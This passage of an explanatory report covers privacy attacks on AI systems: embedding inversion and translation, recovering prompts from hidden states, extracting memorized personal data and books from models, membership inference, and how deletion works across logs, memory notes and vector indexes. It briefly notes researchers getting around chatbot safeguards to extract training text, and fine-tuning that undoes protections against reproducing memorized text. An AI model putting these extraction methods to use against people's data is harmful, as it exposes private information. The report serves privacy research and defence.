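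Results were much worse for hospital notes. Between encoders of different families, the right vector ranked first for only 1 to 60% of notes, depending on the pair, and for 12% or fewer in half of the pairs. The average similarity between the translated and true vectors barely fell, so the translations probably landed in the right area, where many notes resemble each other. The researchers also tried to infer diagnoses by picking the ten disease descriptions, out of 2,673, that were closest to each translated vector. At least one was right for 9 to 36% of notes, compared with 76 to 100% when they used the correct encoder.

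This might work better or worse in a real theft. In the experiments, both sets of training vectors came from the same collection, and the researchers then applied the translator to hospital notes. A thief would train on the hospital's own vectors, which should help. But the thief would have to guess what kind of texts to give the known encoder, and a bad guess could ruin the translation.

The researchers also translated the vectors of 50 Enron emails and reconstructed texts from the translations without access to the original encoder. For some pairs of encoders, a language model applying the same lenient test as before classified as many as 80% of the reconstructions as leaking information. The texts were garbled but included names of people and companies, dates, financial information and lunch orders. From a subject line about "Enron Bashing on Frontline", the attack produced a phrase about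 an employee's complaint to the public, with the company's name misspelled.

The attack works much better with more stolen vectors. For one pair of encoders, the share of correct matches was 1% with 10,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, 81% with 50,000, and 92% with 500,000. Training took one to seven days on a graphics processor and often failed. Between unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% within the time allowed, and an attacker would have to identify the successful runs without knowing the correct matches.

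*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) removed most of these difficulties with a translator that is close to a plain rotation. The program sorts each set of vectors into 20 clusters, then looks for the pairing under which the similarities between clusters in one set best match those in the other. It repeats this 30 times, because a single pairing can be wrong. The program then describes each vector by its similarity to each of the paired clusters, which can be compared across the two formats. It uses these descriptions to match vectors roughly across the two sets, finds the rotation that fits the matches, and then improves the matches and the rotation in turn.

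This method needs about 26,000 vectors from each encoder and takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The right vector came first in 96 to 100% of cases for every pair of encoders, and in about 90% even when the matching went wrong. So a company with far fewer vectors than vec2vec was trained on can no longer assume that its secret encoder protects them. However, Dar tested alignment on the same Wikipedia-based collection and did not try to recover any text. All the encoders tested returned 768 numbers, while OpenAI's smaller encoder returns 1,536, so a rotation alone wouldn't be enough to translate between them.

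### Noise that no longer hides the text

A company can also add a small random number to each entry of a vector before storing it. The usual choice is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, because Morris and colleagues found that this made vec2text fail but hardly affected search.

If the noise added to each entry of a 768-entry vector has a typical size of 0.01, its total length is about √(768 × 0.01²) = √0.0768 ≈ 0.28, while the vector itself has a length of 1. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the vector, so the cosine similarity between the noisy vector and the original is about 1/√1.0768 ≈ 0.96. This is close enough for search, because relevant and irrelevant texts usually differ by more. Noise ten times as strong would have a length of 2.8 and cut the similarity to 0.34, and search would stop working.

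A noise length of 0.28 is large for vec2text, which corrects each guess using the difference between the guess's vector and the original's. Suppose a guess is wrong in only one detail and has a similarity of 0.99 to the original. Without noise, the two vectors are √(2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.14 apart, so once the noise is added, most of the difference between them is noise. If the attacker can only use an encoder that adds fresh noise each time, the guess's vector is noisy too, and the combined noise has a length of √2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39.

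But someone who can run the encoder without noise can still check guesses. When the exact sentence and a guess with a similarity of 0.99 are both compared with the noisy vector, the exact sentence scores about 0.01 higher on average. The noise changes this gap by only about 0.0014, so the exact sentence will almost always score higher. A thief with a list of towns could therefore still test which one belongs in the driver's message, though the noise would hide much smaller differences.

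This may explain why noise of 0.01 had almost no effect on ZSinvert, which also scores candidates with a noise-free encoder. ZSinvert's F1 stayed between 50 and 60 for all four encoders.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, gave the attacker less, namely only an encoder that adds noise to everything. They train a network to remove the noise first. Normally such a network learns by comparing its output with the clean vector, but this attacker never has one. Wang and colleagues use a formula by the statistician Charles Stein, which estimates the squared error from the noisy vector alone:

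‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

Here y is the noisy vector, h(y) is the network's cleaned version, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and d is the number of entries. The term div h(y) measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. If the network returns y unchanged, the first part is 0 and div h(y) is d, so the formula gives dσ², or 0.0768. This is the average squared length of the noise, which is the error of a network that removes none of it. Because the formula doesn't use the clean vector, the network can learn to lower its error without clean examples.

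The attacker then trains a version of vec2text on the cleaned vectors and also cleans the vector of each guess during correction. The table shows BLEU and F1 scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, for texts of up to 32 tokens. BLEU measures shared sequences of words.

| Attack | GTR: BLEU | GTR: F1 | GTE: BLEU | GTE: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text, no noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| vec2text trained without noise, used on noisy vectors | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
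| vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Noise removed first | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| ZSinvert | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Wang and colleagues describe the rise in BLEU from 0.19 to 0.49 as a relative improvement of 154%. The higher score is still about a fifth below what vec2text reaches when no noise is added. Removing the noise raised BLEU from 0.17 to 0.49 on medical exam questions, but only from 0.05 to 0.08 on news articles, which were longer. These scores measure overlap in wording, so they don't show how often the attack recovers a name.

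ZSinvert did far worse in Wang and colleagues' tests than in the original study, which reported an F1 of 0.54 for GTR at the same noise level. Part of the reason may be that the attacker in their tests never sees a noise-free score. The two studies also used different texts. Until somebody reconciles their results, the evidence that ZSinvert works despite noise is weaker than the original study suggests.

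The denoising attack assumes that the attacker knows the strength of the noise or can estimate it. An attacker with access to the noisy encoder can encode the same text ten times and estimate the standard deviation to within about 1%. Someone who holds only an old copy of the vectors can't do that, but if the vectors had length 1 before the noise was added and weren't rescaled afterwards, their average length reveals its strength. A rough guess may also be enough, since the network trained for noise of 0.01 still reached a BLEU score of 0.40 when the noise was twice as strong. The attacker also needs an encoder to produce training pairs. If the original encoder is lost, the old vectors would first have to go through something like vec2vec, and nobody has shown that the two attacks work together.

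### Why a model's internal states give away the prompt

Some systems store or send hidden states, the vectors that a language model computes for every token. Słowikowski and Majewski give the example of a device that runs the first layers of a model and sends only the hidden states to a server, so the text never leaves the device.

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that such states almost surely determine the prompt applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots. For two different prompts, it considers all the weights that would make the model give both the same vector at the last token. Because the model consists of smooth operations, the squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, just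 as a curve has no area. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights that copy the first differing token into the last vector, which separates the prompts.

The weights that give the two prompts the same last vector therefore take up no volume, and a model with random starting weights has zero probability of having them. Training doesn't change this, because a training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into one without volume. Since there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once. It requires random starting weights and smooth operations, and someone could break it on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts in each of several models and found no pair with the same last vector.

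The recovery algorithm SipIt tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first stored state, then moves to the next position. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most a million tries. SipIt uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered 20-token prompts this way in 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. On two larger models with weights rounded to four bits, it recovered every prompt after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

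If only the last vector is stored, the attacker can't confirm the first token before guessing the second. That vector depends on all 20 tokens, and there are about 10⁹⁴ possible combinations, far too many to try. The step-by-step method also doesn't apply to many text encoders, including those built on BERT, because they read a text in both directions and the state at the first position depends on the words that follow.

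An attacker using Słowikowski and Majewski's slower method can tell whether the recovered text is right without having the original. After choosing each token, the method checks how well that token reproduces the stored state. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger when the method had made a mistake than when it hadn't. The mistakes were mostly in common function words. The method recovered content words, which are the ones that might identify someone, almost perfectly.

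### Newer defences and their tests

Apart from adding noise, the simplest proposed defence is to multiply all vectors by a secret number. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that this gives no protection, because an attacker can rescale every vector to length 1.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) presents SPARSE, a method that protects embeddings by adding noise to them. The owner chooses what to protect, such as names of diseases. A program compares sentences that contain those words with copies that lack them, and learns which entries of the vector differ most. Those entries get more noise than the others. A parameter ε sets the amount of noise, with smaller values meaning more. Tsai and colleagues tested SPARSE against vec2text and two older attacks,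 GEIA and MLC. GEIA writes whole sentences, while MLC only predicts which words occur.

| | No noise | Even noise, ε = 10 | SPARSE, ε = 10 | SPARSE, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive words found by vec2text | 60% | 22% | 19% | 4% |
| Sensitive words found by GEIA | 25% | 21% | 16% | 7% |
| Sensitive words found by MLC | 53% | 33% | 30% | 18% |
| Usefulness of the vectors, out of 100 | 74 | 61 | 65 | 34 |

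The last row measures how well the vectors show which sentences have similar meanings. At ε = 5, the defence reduces vec2text's success to 4% but also makes the vectors much less useful. MLC, the simplest attack, still finds 18% of the sensitive words, so a test against vec2text alone would have made the defence look much stronger than it is. With less noise, SPARSE is hardly better than evenly spread noise. On hospital notes at ε = 10, SPARSE cut the share of disease names that vec2text found from 70% to 18%, while evenly spread noise cut it to 23%.

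None of these three attacks tries to remove the noise first, as the attack of Wang and colleagues does, so it is unclear how much protection would remain against an attack that did. SPARSE also works only for what the owner lists. Because the total amount of noise stays the same, everything else gets less noise than it would if the noise were spread evenly. If a company protected only the names of illnesses in the driver's message, her job and town might be easier to recover.

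Feng and colleagues' method, SHAQ, replaces the document's vector with the vectors of ten different questions that the document could answer. A language model writes the questions, and their vectors are stored in random order. A user's query finds the document through the most similar question, and somebody who inverts a stored vector gets only a question. Feng and colleagues tested SHAQ with vec2text on documents from ten collections, cut to 32 tokens. On average, the recovered text contained 91% of the document's words without a defence, 40% with noise of 0.01, and 27% with SHAQ. The SHAQ figure rose to 34% when the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked and tried to combine several vectors. Search worked about as well as before in most collections.

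The tests used only vec2text and counted shared words without checking whether those words were sensitive. The ten questions together contained 48 to 80% of a document's words. The share was highest for short questions from Quora, which resemble chat messages more than the other collections do. For a message as short as the driver's, the language model might well write "Can a bus driver in Harnwick with stiff-person syndrome keep working?", and a thief who recovered that question would have everything in the original.

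## Personal data memorized in model weights

A model's weights are shaped by all of its training data, whereas an embedding encodes a single text. If a chatbot company trains a model on the bus driver's message, no single weight corresponds to her, and nobody can look up her sentence like a row in a database. To check for memorized data, researchers usually have to prompt the model and see what it writes. The results are hard to interpret because a model can also guess a personal detail correctly.

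### Three kinds of memorization

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls memorization verbatim if a model supplies a personal detail when given the exact words that preceded it in the training data. An example might be a model completing "I drive a bus in Harnwick and have" with "stiff-person syndrome". Memorization is associative if a name is enough, as when a request for a named person's email address returns the correct one. In free recall, a general request for a list of email addresses produces real ones. The paper calls this "extractable memorization", a term that other researchers use more broadly.

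An attacker can exploit verbatim memorization only if they already have part of the memorized document. Associative memorization requires only a name, and the model's output is already linked to that person. Free recall requires no prior knowledge, but the attacker can't choose whose data the model reveals.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for verbatim memorization. A researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success if the model writes the other 50 exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats a successful extraction as evidence that the text is inside the model. This inference is sound if the text is long and unusual, but a good model can also complete a predictable sentence it has never seen.

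In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model reproduces its training text exactly. They gave OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion parameters, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from articles dated after that data ended. When the model had to write the next 10 tokens, it got about 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the newer ones exactly right. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore good prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

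Cooper and colleagues accept that a passage is memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives to almost all comparable passages it can't have seen. If N is the number of unseen passages and n of them score at least as high as the passage in question, they compute

(1 + n) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 5,000 unseen passages score as high, the result is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. A small value means that prediction alone would rarely produce a score this high.

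Personal details are usually short, so it is important to check whether a model could have guessed them. A short string can still be good evidence of memorization if it is hard to predict. There are 10 billion possible strings of ten digits, so a model that writes someone's correct ten-digit phone number is unlikely to be guessing, unless the prompt included most of the digits.

### Memorized but out of reach

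A model can memorize a passage even if nobody could get it to write that passage. The probability that a model writes a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model will write the whole passage about once in 194 attempts. At 0.4 per token, it will do so about once in 8 × 10¹⁹ attempts, far more than anyone could make. A passage with these lower probabilities may still be far more probable than comparable text that was not in the training data.

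Cooper and colleagues found that a model can memorize a lot of text that is impractical to extract. They tested *The Da Vinci Code* on Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download, and set the threshold for memorization using a book by the same author that came out after the model's training. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel. An attacker making 100,000 attempts per passage could extract 12.3% word for word. Extracting the most weakly memorized passages at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

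More than half of the novel had left a measurable trace in the weights, but ordinary prompting could not reveal it. Personal data may also leave traces that ordinary prompting cannot reveal.

### Repetition and size

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 write large amounts of text, then used membership scores to pick out the pieces that were probably training data. The results included sensitive information, according to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025). To measure how worrying a memorized text is, Carlini and colleagues called it k-eidetic if the model can reproduce it and at most k training documents contain it. A low k is worse for privacy because a common phrase is in thousands of documents, while a name with a phone number may be in only one or two. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues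 extracted gigabytes of training data from several models and found a way around the training that normally kept ChatGPT from reciting its training data.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tried to extract personal data from seven models with 70 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on a collection that includes the Enron emails. They prompted each model thousands of times, for instance with a blank email header, and compared the output with 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the training data.

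Most of what the models wrote was invented. When prompted for contact details, one model with 1.3 billion parameters produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were real. Counting every plausible address as a leak would therefore exaggerate the risk about sixtyfold.

How often an address occurred in the training data made a large difference.

| Times in the training data | Email addresses | Recovered in at least one run | Share |
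|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

An address can easily occur 50 times, because an email signature is repeated in every message and quoted reply. Phone numbers followed the same pattern, rising from 1.4% to 26.3%. These figures pool all 63 runs, so a single attack would recover fewer.

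The number of real addresses also rose with model size. In a family of models that differ only in size, prompting with a blank header produced 6 real addresses per run at 160 million parameters and 263 at 1.4 billion. A smaller share of the larger models' output was made up.

This is fairly good news for the bus driver, because she typed her message once, and a text that occurs once is rarely recoverable from models of this size. However, Al Sahili and colleagues used a public benchmark of passages that occur only once in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, their best method picked the exact next 50 for about half of the passages. These passages must be much easier to extract than average, since Cooper and colleagues found a rate below 1% for Wikipedia with a far larger model. But the result shows that a model can memorize a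 passage from a single document.

The largest extractions so far are of books. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial chatbot models, in some cases only after bypassing the safeguards. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on other books yielded 10% or less. Famous novels are probably among the most heavily memorized texts, because copies and quotations of them are all over the web. The finding matters for personal data mainly because it shows that safeguards on a model's output can leave the memorized text in the model.

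### Recall or guesswork

Researchers usually test whether models memorize personal data by using email addresses and phone numbers, since a program can check them. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies mostly measured guesswork. They tested three models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters. All three were trained on a public collection of web pages, so the researchers could look up whether a given address was in the training data. They searched pages in 32 languages and collected cases where a single name appeared near an email address and a phone number.

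When the prompt was the 100 tokens before the detail, the largest model got 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers right. For every case, the researchers then measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt:

c = (longest run of characters that prompt and answer share) / (length of the answer)

Suppose a page lists a fax number, 555 0142, followed by a phone number, 555 0143. Six of the phone number's seven digits are already in the prompt, so c is 0.86, and a model could easily get the number right without having memorized it. The average c was 0.90 for the email addresses that the largest model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When the researchers counted only cases with c below 0.5, almost no correct answers remained in any language.

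Given only names, the models did even worse, getting fewer than 1 email address in 1,000 right. About 80% of the correct addresses were at common public providers, mostly Gmail, and these typically had the person's name before the @ sign. In free recall, real details made up less than 1% of the output, and some of the addresses were general ones beginning with "info" or "service".

The best evidence for guesswork is a comparison with details from outside the training data. When the prompt contained strong cues, the models could also reconstruct addresses that they had never seen. (A correct guess still exposes somebody's address, but deleting that person's data before training wouldn't have prevented it.)

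Luo and colleagues' method is better at exposing false alarms than at finding real memorization. It excludes cases with strong cues, which rules out many ordinary email addresses because most contain part of the owner's name. Memorization may have contributed in those cases, but a memorized address looks the same as a good guess. The models were also small by current standards, and the researchers didn't test what happens when a company trains a model further.

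Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested how model size and further training affect leakage. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, has 671 billion parameters. They took the names and email addresses of Enron employees, removed every address that followed one of six obvious formats, such as firstname.surname, and drew 200 from the rest. They also invented 100 employees with Enron addresses as decoys. A model could produce a decoy's address only by guessing.

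The researchers asked each model for the 200 addresses and counted those it gave exactly within ten attempts. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training used 1,052 short factual questions that contained no email addresses. Afterwards the researchers asked for the addresses again, and also asked each model to list whatever Enron addresses it could.

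| Model | Parameters | Addresses recalled from a name, of 200 (before → after) | Real addresses listed without a name (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1 → 10 | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 10 → 27 | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 31 → 74 | 50 → 83 |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, the share of addresses recalled from a name rose from 0.155 to 0.370. The researchers also tracked decoy addresses during training, and none came up. About 82% of the addresses the model listed without being given a name were real, both before and after training, so it hadn't just started to write more addresses of every kind.

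The decoys are a weaker control than they look because their addresses combined a fragment of the name with a two-digit number, which is harder to guess than most real addresses. A model that had learned how Enron formed its addresses might still guess one in a less common format than the six the researchers removed. Real employees whose addresses were never published would have been a fairer control. Zhang and Mireshghallah also didn't measure overlap between name and address as Luo and colleagues did, and they reported each model at the point in training where its recall was highest, which probably inflates the increase somewhat. Still, a rise from 31 to 74 is much too large to be chance.

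Their evidence also comes from a single collection, the Enron emails, which courts, researchers and websites have copied for more than twenty years. A model may therefore have seen many of the addresses repeatedly, and Makhlouf and colleagues' results suggest that extraction works best on repeated data. An address that was once on a local club's website would probably be much harder to recover.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Luo and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters on details scattered across the web. Zhang and Mireshghallah tested models of up to 671 billion parameters on a widely copied collection. Their smallest model, the closest in size to those of Luo and colleagues, at first recalled only 1 address in 200. The evidence supports Luo and colleagues' warning that earlier studies exaggerated the leakage. It doesn't support the broader conclusion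 that large models hold hardly any personal data, because they tested no large models.

### What further training brings out

Reinforcement learning on factual questions couldn't have taught the models anyone's email address, because the questions contained none. If the extra answers weren't guesses, the addresses must already have been in the weights, and the training only made them easier to extract. But the questions may have been more closely related to the addresses than the word "unrelated" suggests. One asks for a named person's birthday, and practice at recalling obscure facts about people might well carry over to their contact details.

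In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with books. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, in one experiment only on novels by Haruki Murakami. Then they gave the models summaries of passages from other authors' books. Before this training, GPT-4o reproduced on average 7.4% of a book, counting runs of at least five matching words, and never more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, but training on artificial stories had little effect. They conclude that training on text the models had probably seen before restored their ability to reproduce other memorized text.

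The effect can be seen at each stage in Llama 3.1 405B, because its developer, Meta, released both the raw model and the version trained further to act as an assistant. The raw model reproduced up to 92% of a book. The assistant version reproduced 10.5 to 24.5%, and 49.7 to 80.3% after training on Murakami. Liu and colleagues write that the assistant training "hides memorization rather than removing it".

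The percentages need some caution. When Liu and colleagues tested models on authors other than the one they had trained on, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 6% were in runs of 50 or more. Cooper and colleagues list this study among those that rely on short matches without comparing them to text the model can't have seen. Liu and colleagues did estimate how much overlap arises by chance, and it was far less than they measured, but they didn't test new books by the same authors. The long runs are hard to dispute. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

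These results limit what a company can learn by testing a model before release. A test measures only what the testers could extract from that version with the prompts they tried. Someone who has the weights can train them further later, and researchers may publish better extraction methods. Common checks might also miss the effects of further training. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused requests for addresses just as often after the reinforcement learning as before. Zhang and Mireshghallah also tracked the smallest model's general knowledge during the training, and it answered those questions about as well as before.

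The risk depends on who can train the model. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Gemini through the companies' paid services, and Gemini's output filter blocked some of the books. A company can tighten such a filter or close the service. Once it publishes a model's weights, it can't control how other people train or filter their copies, and even a reliable method of removing data from weights wouldn't reach those copies.

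### When outside information arrives

Weights can also become identifying without further training if somebody finds new information to combine with them. An attacker who extracts the driver's sentence from a model can use the newspaper report on her walk to link it to her, just as with the entry in the chat log. The attacker may have extracted the sentence years before the report appeared, or may extract it afterwards from weights they still have.

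Companies often remove names from text before they train on it, but the rest of the text remains. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested how well removing names protects people. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more, each with a made-up drug that only that patient took. They trained two models on these records, repeating the added ones up to 64 times, and then measured the probability each model assigned to the made-up drug when given the beginning of that patient's record.

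When software removed names, addresses and similar details before training, the models gave the drug about the same probability as when it removed nothing. Having a language model replace rare details, including the drug, with plausible false ones helped much more. Repetition generally made the leak worse. The experiment measured probabilities and didn't try to extract whole records, so it shows that the rare detail stays in the weights but not how easily an attacker could get it out. A rare drug could help identify a real patient, much as the illness could identify the driver.

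Outside information can help someone extract personal data from a model, as well as link that data to a name. Suppose an AI company copied a club's web page for training while the page listed a volunteer's phone number, and the club later removed the number at the volunteer's request. Someone could give the rest of the page, which is still online, to a model trained on the earlier copy and see whether it produces the number.

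Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, ran tests of this sort on seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They prompted the models with the 200 tokens that came before an email address, phone number or Twitter handle on a web page. A 6-billion-parameter model known to have trained on these pages completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers. Nazare and colleagues didn't check how much of each answer was already in the prompt, so by Luo and colleagues' reasoning, some of these successes are probably guesses.

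When Nazare and colleagues rephrased the prompt text in English, the models gave only about a quarter to a third as many correct email addresses and handles. Close translations often reduced the number less. One multilingual model still gave 69% of the email addresses when the prompt was in Spanish, though a search for a sample of the translations found none online. A company that tests only English prompts may therefore miss leaks in other languages. An attacker who has the original page has a much better chance of extracting the data than one who only remembers roughly what it said, so web archives, which keep old pages word for word, may be a useful source of prompts.

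### Testing whether a text was in the training data

An attacker may also find a complete text, such as the question the driver posted on the patients' forum, and want to know whether a model was trained on it. If the chatbot company's model was, that would be evidence that she had used the chatbot.

Membership inference looks for signs that a model finds a text less surprising than it should. One of the simplest methods takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text and divides it by the length of the text after ordinary file compression:

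score = log P(text) / compressed length

Dividing by the compressed length corrects for text that is easy to predict because it is repetitive. The logarithm is negative, so a score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

Researchers usually report the quality of such tests as an AUC, the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

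*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, using models with 1 to 32 billion parameters whose training data is public. It matched texts from inside and outside that data for wording and, where possible, for date and quality, so that a method couldn't succeed just by telling old pages from new ones. The best methods, including the simple compression method, reached an average AUC of 0.68. The compression method reached 0.59 on the web pages, code and papers that make up most of the training data, and did best on a curated set of mathematics problems. Scores improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and hardly at all after that.

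When Shi and colleagues used training texts that differed in kind from the outside texts, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42. High AUCs from less careful comparisons may therefore reflect the choice of texts more than the model. On passages with personal data, Luo and colleagues got AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.60.

Attacks that use more computation haven't done much better. An attacker can train many similar models, some with the text and some without, and see which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) did this for models with up to 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, and the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that one attack on a very small model caught 2.5 times as many training texts as chance would, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of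 texts that weren't in the training data. The advantage shrank on larger models.

An attacker would learn little about the driver even from the better result. If the attacker initially put the chance that the model had trained on her sentence at 1 in 100, a positive result from that test would raise it to about 2.5 in 100. The corresponding check on a stored embedding is nearly conclusive.

Strongly memorized text is an exception. If a model completes a long, unusual passage word for word, but doesn't do so for similar passages that can't have been in its training data, then by Cooper and colleagues' reasoning it was almost certainly trained on that passage. A low score is much weaker evidence that a passage wasn't used, since models don't memorize most of what they train on.

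Even a perfect test would not show how the driver's sentence got into the training data. If the company also trains on public web pages, it might have copied the sentence from the patients' forum, and she may never have typed it into the chatbot.

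## What deletion removes and what it leaves

If the bus driver asks the chatbot company to delete her message, the company may already hold up to seven traces of it, two of them in models. Companies often start with a base model, which was trained on a huge general collection of text, and train it further on their own data to get a fine-tuned model. Either model may have been trained on her message. Deleting one trace doesn't delete the others, and "deleted" usually means something different for each.

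| Trace | What "deleted" usually means | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | The chat leaves her account at once, and the company erases it after a set period | Search the company's databases for a distinctive phrase |
| Backup | Nothing changes until the backup expires | Restore the backup on a test machine and search it |
| Embedding | Searches skip it, but the numbers stay on disk until a cleanup | Read the index files directly, without using the search function |
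| Saved memory note | Nothing changes unless she deletes the note as well | Open the list of saved notes |
| Summary | The old text stays until the service rewrites it | Open the summary, if the service shows it |
| Fine-tuned model | The company leaves her message out of the next training run | Try to extract the message, though failure proves little |
| Base model | The same, but the next run may be years away | The same |

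The driver can check only the note and perhaps the summary. The company can test the whole chain by adding an invented message that contains a unique phrase, deleting it in the normal way and then searching for it everywhere. This works even for the embedding, because the company can encode the message again and search the raw files for an identical vector.

### Logs, backups and saved notes

Hard deletion erases a record's contents from a database. Soft deletion only marks the record so that searches skip it, while the contents stay on disk. OpenAI's *How to delete your account* promises hard deletion of chats, apart from the exceptions already mentioned. Because of the court order in the *New York Times* case, the legal exception for some months covered even chats that users had chosen to delete.

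Companies rarely edit backups, which are copies of whole systems kept for recovering from failures. Backups normally expire on a schedule, so the driver's message may survive in one for weeks or months after it is deleted from the live database. If the company restores that backup in the meantime, the message comes back unless the company has kept a list of deletions and repeats them.

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so someone who wants it to forget a fact has to delete both the memory and the chat where the fact first came up. According to OpenAI, the fact may also remain in the memory summary, archived chats, files in the user's library and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. A file that the user saved from a chat also remains after the chat is deleted.

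Claude writes its notes during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*, so a note about the driver's job could exist before she has second thoughts. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reported that users have been able to view and delete the notes by topic since August 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* explains that "pause" keeps the stored notes but stops Claude using them, while "reset" deletes them permanently.

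Artifacts, Anthropic's term for the documents and small programs Claude makes for a user, can have their own retention period, but those published with a public link aren't deleted when it ends. Copies can easily spread through public links, and TechRepublic reports that shared Claude chats turned up in Google Search in July.

### Why a vector database only marks entries

The embedding is harder to remove because of how vector databases search. Comparing a query with every stored vector is too slow when there are many millions of them, so most databases use a graph instead. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced the most common kind, HNSW, short for "hierarchical navigable small world".

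In an HNSW index, every vector is a point with links to a few similar vectors, perhaps 16. A search starts at one point, compares the query with that point's neighbours and moves to the closest one. It repeats this until no neighbour is closer to the query than the current point.

Searching millions of points this way would take too many small steps, so the index has layers. The bottom layer contains every vector, and each higher layer contains a random selection of the vectors in the layer below. With a common setting for 16 links, each layer has about one-sixteenth as many vectors as the one below, so a million vectors give layers of roughly 1,000,000, 62,500, 3,900, 240, 15 and 1. The search crosses the sparse upper layers in a few long jumps, then takes shorter ones as it moves down. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far and stops when their neighbours no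 longer improve the list.

The program can easily add the driver's vector by searching for the vectors nearest to it and linking each one to hers in both directions. If one of those neighbours then has too many links, the program removes some of them. Over time, many links run in only one direction, and some vectors link to hers without a link back.

Removing a person's vector from a search graph breaks every path that ran through it, which can make other vectors hard to find. To repair the damage, the program has to find the points that linked to the removed one, but each point stores only its outgoing links. The program can search the graph for the incoming links or maintain a second list of them, which takes more space and slows every update. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) timed three existing ways of removing vectors from a collection of ten million and found that a deletion took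 2 to 14 times as long as an insertion.

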